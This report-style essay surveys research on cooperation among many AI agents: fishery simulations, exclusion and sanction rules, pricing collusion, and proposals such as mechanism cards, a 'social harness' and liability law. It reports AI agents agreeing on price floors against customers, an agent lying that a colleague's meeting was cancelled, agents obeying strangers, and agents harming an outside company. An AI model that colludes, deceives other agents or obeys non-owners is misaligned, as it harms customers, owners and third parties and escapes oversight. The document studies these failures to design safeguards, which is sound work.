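If believing a true claim does as much good as believing a lie does harm, an agent should believe uncheckable claims as long as fewer than half are lies. If the harm is four times the good, the threshold drops to one in five. Above the threshold, distrust protects the group, but the group also loses any information that only honest agents have. Anthropic points out that human institutions avoid applying a single level of trust. Courts, for example, give less weight to witnesses with something to gain but still protect a lone witness.

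### Exclusion

Exclusion works best when the damage is quick and the culprit is obvious, as in the fishery, where everybody sees every catch. If the four honest agents expel the greedy one after the first month, they can take 2.5 tons each in the second month, which lets the lake recover to 100 tons, and 12.5 tons each month from then on. Each finishes the year with 137.5 tons, more than the 120 it would have had if all five agents had been honest. If they first try halving their catches and expel the greedy agent a month later, the stock has fallen to 20 tons by then, and each ends the year with 110.

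The same arithmetic gives a majority a reason to expel an honest member. If four agents expel the fifth at the start, they get 150 tons each instead of 120. Expulsion protects honest agents only if the group needs evidence of wrongdoing before it can expel anyone.

Rehm let agents write and vote on such rules in a fishery that could not feed all five of them, so removal was a response to scarcity rather than a punishment for cheating. Under the same law, agents voted for an immediate removal 8% of the time when they saw the name of the agent it would remove, and 55% of the time when the removal would come in a later round. Timing mattered more than the name, since agents voted for an immediate removal only 15% of the time even when it did not name the agent. Groups may therefore find it easier to agree on a rule about future offenders than to expel a particular agent.

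Reminding agents that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning lowered their support for removing another agent by 28 percentage points, compared with 10 points for telling them that the removed agent would not survive. This should help protect innocent agents, but it slows the group down when it has to act fast. All seven groups that first removed an agent within three rounds finished without starvation, compared with one of the six that waited at least six rounds. Rehm treats this as only suggestive, because the groups that acted early may have been healthier anyway.

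As exploiters become rarer, a larger share of the agents a test flags will be honest. Suppose a test flags 90% of exploiters but also 10% of honest agents. In a market with 2 exploiters and 98 honest agents, it would flag about 2 exploiters and 10 honest agents, so excluding every flagged agent would mostly exclude honest ones. When such errors are likely, suspending agents does less harm than banning them. *Taming "Zombie" Agents* (2026) tested a system that suspends a compromised agent so that it cannot influence the others, but lets it return later. Under attack, this system lost less accuracy than the alternatives, which included removing agents permanently.

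Excluding an uncooperative agent does not always directly help the rest of the group. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) used language-model agents to rerun an experiment in which four players could each contribute up to 10 points to a fund that doubled. They could also vote to exclude one player from a round, in which case the fund grew by only half. If three players contribute everything and the fourth nothing, each contributor gets 15 points whether or not they exclude the free-rider. Exclusion only denies the free-rider its 25 points, so in that game it helps the contributors only if it makes somebody contribute later.

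### Sanctions

A sanction can remove an agent's reason to offend without expelling it from the group. In the fishery, the greedy agent takes 20 tons more than its share each month, so a fine of slightly more than that would cancel the gain. The fine would also spare the other agents, unlike the punisher's plan to take 40 tons a month. But the sanction has to remain in force. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) simulated ten agents with fixed rules and found that cooperation collapsed rapidly once punishment stopped.

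A platform that penalizes all aggressive behaviour may also remove the agents that deter defection by punishing it. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) modelled an authority that could fine defectors, cooperators who punish defectors, or cooperators who reward others. Fining only defectors produced the most cooperation. Fining punishers as well reduced cooperation appreciably, because they had been limiting defection, while fining rewarders as well made almost no difference. An operator that treated all six behaviours in Kulshreshtha and colleagues' list as equally bad could make the mistake of penalizing punishers.

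Language models may not be good at punishing the right agent, however. In simulations for *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the option to punish slightly lowered contributions to a common fund. With models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, agents that contributed more also received more punishment. People sometimes punish contributors too, often in revenge. Revenge does not explain the models' behavior, because receiving punishment in one round had almost no relation to punishing in the next. A program converted the models' free-text decisions into numbers, so the exact amounts are uncertain.

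Agents rarely seem to choose this kind of enforcement. In all 30 runs of *Internal vs. External* (2026) in which agents deliberated about their own rules, none proposed that an agent should pay to punish another. They preferred penalties applied by the system or an overseer. That may be wise. According to *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025), in experiments with sixteen groups of people, punishment of contributors was widespread and in some groups cancelled the benefit of punishing free-riders. When offenders could retaliate, cooperators became less willing to punish them and cooperation broke down. With a central penalty, honest agents don't have to pay to punish others or face retaliation, but they depend on the overseer to identify the offender correctly.

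## What follows for deploying many agents together

An overseer may have to break up cooperation as well as protect it, because agents can cooperate at the expense of people outside the group, which economists call collusion.

Anthropic had between three and eight agents act as sellers in a pricing game. They all paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had agreed on explicit price floors. Without one, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

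The sellers had solved a social dilemma. Each could have gained by undercutting the others, and all earned more because nobody did, but their customers paid higher prices. The matched prices are weaker evidence of collusion than the price floors, since honest competitors with equal costs would also charge the same price. The important measure is how far the price stays above the competitive level, and Anthropic gives no figure for that.

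Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, measured collusion among agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. The agents set prices repeatedly and could not communicate with each other. The competitive price is the one self-interested sellers would choose if they met only once.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
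| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| Two agents, one of them short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one a smaller model | 21% |

A short-sighted seller gives little weight to a future price war, and a seller that cannot see its rival's past prices cannot tell when the rival has undercut it. Impatience and undetected cheating also undermine cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Much of what helps agents cooperate will therefore help them collude. A difference in model size did not help customers, because the smaller model followed the larger one's prices.

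Agents may even help each other when they have nothing to gain. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) summarizes an August investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. Greenblatt reports that some OpenAI agents risked or gave up their own tasks to help others while the agents as a group harmed an outside company, Hugging Face. Tewolde argues that tests of cooperation should identify who benefits and who loses. How anyone can act on the answer depends on how much of the system they control.

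### An operator who controls every agent

A company that runs all the agents itself can choose their models, prompts, roles and rules, and can use fewer agents. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) had agents arrange a meeting between a professor and several teaching assistants, a task that one agent with all the calendars could have done. With seven assistants, each represented by its own agent, the group succeeded in 20% of runs when every agent used GPT-5.4. It never succeeded when one agent, usually the professor's, used Claude Opus 4.8 instead. The professor's agent had been handling each conversation separately and could not combine the replies. When each agent kept all its conversations in one shared context, the mixed group's success rate rose from 0% to 90%.

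Agents that work on separate parts of a problem may not need to communicate. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in open-source software. They found 266, while agents working independently found 21. But the forum agents used about four times as many tokens, and roughly half of the flaws they found were in code that the independent agents had no instructions to search. In the code that both searched, they found similar numbers of flaws per token. Only 12 of the flaws were the same, so an operator might benefit from using both methods.

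Assigning roles may achieve less than operators expect. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend twelve hours building an online fantasy game. Some groups were told only to form teams, some were given set roles such as artistic direction and play testing, and some had a "CEO" who assigned work. The prompts made little difference, and all the games were bad. The choice of model mattered more. Groups using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 failed to combine much of their code. Those using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this mainly by working in separate files. Only agents using Sonnet 5 both shared files and combined most of their work.

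The operator's rules can matter as much as its models. In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) tested five rules for what happens when a group misses a target. Three agents each hold some resources and decide how much to give towards a shared threshold. If they fall short, the rule determines who is eliminated, much as an operator might shut down an agent or cut its budget. Chen ran the rules on seven models in 228 versions of the game. The table shows the average share of agents eliminated for three of the models.

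| If the group falls short | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody goes until the end, then everybody does | 41% | 23% | 0% |
| A random agent goes each round | 16% | 40% | 21% |
| The agents vote one out each round | 18% | 76% | 47% |
| The poorest agent goes each round | 48% | 71% | 46% |
| The richest agent goes each round | 9% | 37% | 58% |

The best rule for Gemini 3 Pro was the worst for Claude Haiku 4.5, so an operator that changes models may also need to change its rules. Wording also affected the results. When the rule stated who would bear the loss, GPT-5.1 groups sacrificed that agent 81% of the time, up from 22%, although the payoffs were identical. In repeated games, leaving the name out protected the agent only temporarily, because the agents worked out the rule from who had already been sacrificed.

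These experiments support pooling information, choosing models for how well they work together, and testing rules on the models that will be subject to them. The case for mixing models to avoid shared mistakes is weaker. Copies of the same model do fail together, and differences between sellers can disrupt collusion, but in Emergence World, seven of the ten agents in the mixed-model town died, while all ten survived in the all-Claude town.

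Akkil and colleagues also propose having software check certain conditions before an agent can use a tool. An agent under pressure may disobey an instruction not to send money, but it cannot talk its way past a program that blocks the payment. Emergence World used a weak form of this check by letting agents use some tools only in certain places, but the researchers did not test how much harm it prevented. Such a check also stops only the actions its designer thought to restrict.

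### A platform where others bring their agents

A marketplace can do little to change other people's agents, but it can decide which agents to admit, what to record, which contracts to enforce and what to punish. Contracts and mediators have the best experimental support for making selfish agents cooperate, based on their results in CoopEval. They could also help sellers keep prices high, so the marketplace needs a way to stop harmful agreements.

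*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested a system of rules and sanctions against collusion. Two agents repeatedly decided how much of several goods to produce, and they could collude by dividing the market so that each specialized in different goods. In the governed version, a public rulebook listed the offenses, the sanctions and the ways back to good standing. One program looked for signs of collusion in the public market results, and another applied the sanctions and logged each step. Neither program changed the agents' decisions directly.

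Severe collusion fell from 50% of 90 runs to 5.6% when a rulebook, enforced sanctions and a log were introduced together. A written ban in the prompt brought no reliable improvement. The test supports having platforms enforce sanctions, but it is unclear how much each of the three measures contributed. The detector was also set up to look for a known kind of collusion, and the operators of a real platform often would not know what kind to look for.

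Written bans on collusion have had mixed results in other studies. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini did respond to a prompt telling it to avoid collusion. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) found that a warning reduced but did not eliminate high prices between two DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers. Deducting expected legal damages from the sellers' profits brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding a new seller lowered them most. A platform can make it easy for new sellers to join without having to prove wrongdoing.

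Other measures are still only proposals. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) suggests limits on how much of a scarce resource one agent can take, penalties for spreading misinformation, and audits of groups as well as individuals. An experiment by Chugh and colleagues shows why group audits might help. Several agents each asked a professor's agent about the professor's availability on a different weekday, so that one person could piece together the whole week. Each request looked harmless, and in every run the professor's agent disclosed the availability and named the events on the calendar. Only someone who could see all the conversations would have noticed the pattern.

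Sanctions and records depend on verified identity, but it is also a proposal. The evidence for it comes from problems that occur without it, rather than from comparisons of otherwise similar markets with and without it.

### An owner who sends one agent among strangers

Someone who sends a single agent into a market controls neither the rules nor the other agents. Apart from choosing the model, they can mainly decide how readily the agent retaliates and how much it believes what other agents tell it.

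An agent that copies its partner's last move can get stuck in a feud after one accidental defection, so it helps to forgive sometimes. Suppose it forgives each defection with probability g in a long prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. A partner that defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains 2 points at first. In the next round the agent retaliates with probability 1 − g, and the partner then gets 0 instead of 3. If the partner values the next round as much as this one, cheating once does not pay as long as

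3(1 − g) > 2

so the agent can safely forgive just under a third of defections. A partner that defects every time earns 1 + 4g a round, which exceeds the 3 points from cooperating only if g is above 1/2. If the partner cares less about the next round, the agent has to forgive less often.

The agreeable version of Mistral-Nemo described earlier retaliated against only a quarter of defections, so it was far too forgiving by this standard. That experiment shows that an owner can change how often an agent retaliates, but nobody has yet shown that an owner can set the rate accurately and have it hold with unfamiliar partners.

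It is harder to get agents to trust each other only when they should. In another of Chugh and colleagues' experiments, one agent tried to free up time for itself by falsely telling a second agent that one of that agent's commitments had been canceled. The lie worked in every run when both agents used GPT-5.4, and in 20–30% of runs when one of them used Claude Opus 4.8. Some victims acted on the claim even after noting that they had not verified it. The comparison is biased in favor of the pairs that included Claude, because the researchers had refined their attack on the GPT-5.4 pairs.

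*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes similar problems in a live trial. For two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with agents that had their own email accounts, files and chat channels, and many tried to make them misbehave. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners. One disabled its own email program to protect a stranger's secret. The researchers set out to show that such failures can happen, not to measure how often. They also let untrusted people message the agents, against the advice of the software's makers, so a more careful owner might have avoided some of the failures.

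An owner therefore has good evidence that some agents are gullible, but much less evidence about how to protect them. In one of Chugh and colleagues' runs, the professor's agent defeated the lie by demanding proof and offering another time. A rule against cancelling a commitment on a stranger's unverified word looks sensible, and it is easy to follow when the agent can check with the person concerned, but the researchers did not test it as a general defense.

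### Testing and certifying whole systems

Akkil and colleagues argue that developers should test agents for weeks in mixed populations, since an agent that behaves well among copies of itself may behave differently elsewhere. Crime totals in their towns diverged within the first week, so the researchers think shorter tests might give an early warning. It would take many more runs to learn which early signs are reliable.

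Testers would also have to decide which mixtures to try. Four models can fill ten places in 286 different proportions, or in more than a million ways if it matters which model has which role, and each new model adds more. Tests can therefore sample only a few of the populations that an agent will meet. They are more practical for an operator that knows its own mixture than for a developer whose customers could use the agent anywhere.

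One reason to certify the deployed system, and not just the model, is mathematical. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that safety is not compositional, meaning that two agents can each be safe on every input and still form an unsafe system. Suppose one agent can draft payments but not send them, while another sends any payment it finds in an approved folder. Each is harmless alone, but if the first can write to that folder, together they can pay anyone.

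A closed group of agents is mathematically a larger agent, so the limits on proving that a single agent is safe also apply to the group. A certificate can record good evidence about a system, but it cannot guarantee safety in every situation.

Under Chen's proposal, a certificate would cover only one set of rules, in one setting, for one population of models. It would state the remaining risks and what the operator must monitor. Since the safest rule differed between models, the certificate should lapse when the operator changes the model, which would burden companies that update their agents often. A certificate based on a three-player elimination game would also be little evidence of how agents would behave in an office or a market, so each industry would need its own tests.

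### Mechanism cards and the social harness

AI companies often publish model cards, which describe what a model is for, how they tested it and where it falls short. Tewolde proposes similar cards, called mechanism cards, for contracts, reputation systems and other cooperation mechanisms. A card would list what infrastructure the mechanism needs, what it guarantees in theory, which version the researchers tested, how well it worked and what harm it caused.

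A card for CoopEval's contracts, for example, would record that software enforced them automatically and at no cost. Operators of a platform that could not do the same would know not to expect the same results. Cards would take little work to write, and they would make it harder to treat "reputation" or "contracts" as a single thing with a fixed effect. But their value depends on what researchers have tested. Tewolde and colleagues are still studying whether the mechanisms expose weaker agents to exploitation or help agents collude, and a card written before they have results would have to leave its most important entries blank.

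An agent's ordinary software, or harness, manages its memory and its dealings with its owner. Chugh and colleagues propose a more ambitious five-layer "social harness" to manage its dealings with everyone else.

| Layer | What it would do | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Sign messages, so that others know which agent sent them and for whom | Nothing |
| Communication | Deliver group messages reliably and in order, and settle who speaks next | Ordered delivery |
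| Personal firewall | Check messages against the owner's policies and the sender's authority | Nothing |
| Shared norms | Set who may speak, about what, and when a task is finished | Nothing |
| Institutions | Keep records that nobody can secretly alter, investigate, and punish | Nothing |

In the experiments, two honest GPT-5.4 agents typically exchanged more than a hundred messages to arrange one meeting, because they kept thanking and acknowledging each other after they had booked it. A faulty agent could also stall a group by making excuses, because nobody had said how many people had to attend. Rules for when to stop talking and how many attendees are enough would address both problems.

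There is evidence for only one layer of the harness, and it is mixed. Sending messages to the whole group in a fixed order cut the number of messages by a factor of 3 to 25. Success rates stayed the same or rose when all the agents used GPT-5.4, but tended to fall when one used Claude Opus 4.8. Several agents would start writing at once, and their replies were out of date by the time they arrived. The researchers suggest that the group settle who speaks next before anyone starts writing. This would slow the conversation, but they have not measured by how much.

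The other layers have limits too. A signature proves who sent a message but not that it is true, so an agent could still sign a lie about a canceled meeting. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues combined public records with enforced sanctions, and their results lend some support to the institutional layer. Chugh and colleagues leave open who would write the rules and run the institutions.

### Policy recommendations and official standards

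Hammond and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* makes the broadest set of recommendations, including that developers test their agents together before deploying them. Companies may refuse because they want to protect commercial secrets, so governments could arrange the tests through their AI safety institutes. Joint testing is probably the most useful recommendation, since a developer can otherwise only guess how its agent will affect a rival's.

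The report also recommends identifiers for agents, tools for undoing their actions, and documents that track which systems depend on the same models and data, which would show where many agents might fail at once. The tools for undoing actions fit the evidence that uncooperative agents do less damage when others can repair it, but they cannot restore a collapsed fishery or take back a disclosed secret.

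Hammond and colleagues borrow the idea of circuit breakers from finance, where they halt trading when prices move too sharply. These could limit a sudden failure among similar agents, though they would not stop sellers from keeping prices steadily high. Hammond and colleagues expect companies to build the infrastructure that makes their agents more useful but to spend too little on monitoring and incident reporting, which mostly benefit others, so they suggest government support for both. They say it remains unclear what restrictions should contain or where they would be feasible.

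Official standards for agents are at an early stage. NIST, the American standards agency, announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to Shapira and colleagues, its priorities for standardization include agent identity, authorization and security. These priorities are not binding. Standards in these areas would help establish who sent an agent and what it may do, which platforms need to know before they can punish anyone. They would not by themselves require anyone to test how agents behave as a group. The European Union's AI Act has binding rules, but its test for which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk also applies to each model individually.

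### Whether ordinary law and supervision are enough

One could argue that agents need few new rules, because the people and companies that deploy them are already bound by contract law and by laws against fraud and price-fixing. A company that expects to pay for the harm its agents do has a reason to choose better agents and watch them.

The form of the penalty matters. In the economic model on which Garra based the damages experiment, a fixed fine does not lower the price that an established cartel settles on, because the fine is the same however much the cartel overcharges. Damages that grow with the overcharge do lower it. Each extra dollar that a seller overcharges earns it at most a dollar. If victims can recover m times their losses and succeed with probability p, that dollar costs the seller pm dollars on average, so overcharging does not pay when

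pm ≥ 1

American law lets private victims of price-fixing recover three times their losses, so a one-in-three chance of having to pay would be enough to deter it. Garra's results suggest that language models respond to such a penalty. Regulators can also use their existing powers to make collusion harder. The US Justice Department's case against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords, targeted the sharing of information between competitors. Keppo and colleagues' result for sellers with unequal price data fits the theory behind that case.

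The weak point is the probability that anyone will have to pay damages. Garra's simulation took them straight out of the sellers' profits, so nobody had to notice the harm, sue or prove anything. Price-fixing law generally requires an agreement. The sellers in Anthropic's game agreed on price floors, but sellers that match each other's prices through a public board may never make an agreement. Liability for other harms often depends on whether someone failed to take reasonable care. Hammond and colleagues point out that if neither the developer nor the user intended the harm or should have expected it, perhaps neither is liable. Courts can divide responsibility among several companies once each company's part is clear, but it may be unclear when many agents interact.

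Human supervision also has limits. Hammond and colleagues recall that in 2003 an automated American missile defense system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. Its operators had one minute to override the system, but they trusted it. People who supervise thousands of fast exchanges between agents will often have less time, and less reason to suspect that any one exchange matters.

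Ordinary law could still handle many disputes between agents' owners, especially over contracts and payments, where the harm is easy to measure and money can repair it. But a customer who has overpaid can sue only if someone can establish whose agents set the price and what those agents told each other. That evidence would disappear unless platforms verify identities and keep records before anything goes wrong. Where the damage is fast and permanent, as in a fishery that collapses within months, compensation comes too late, and only limits set in advance on what agents can do would help.
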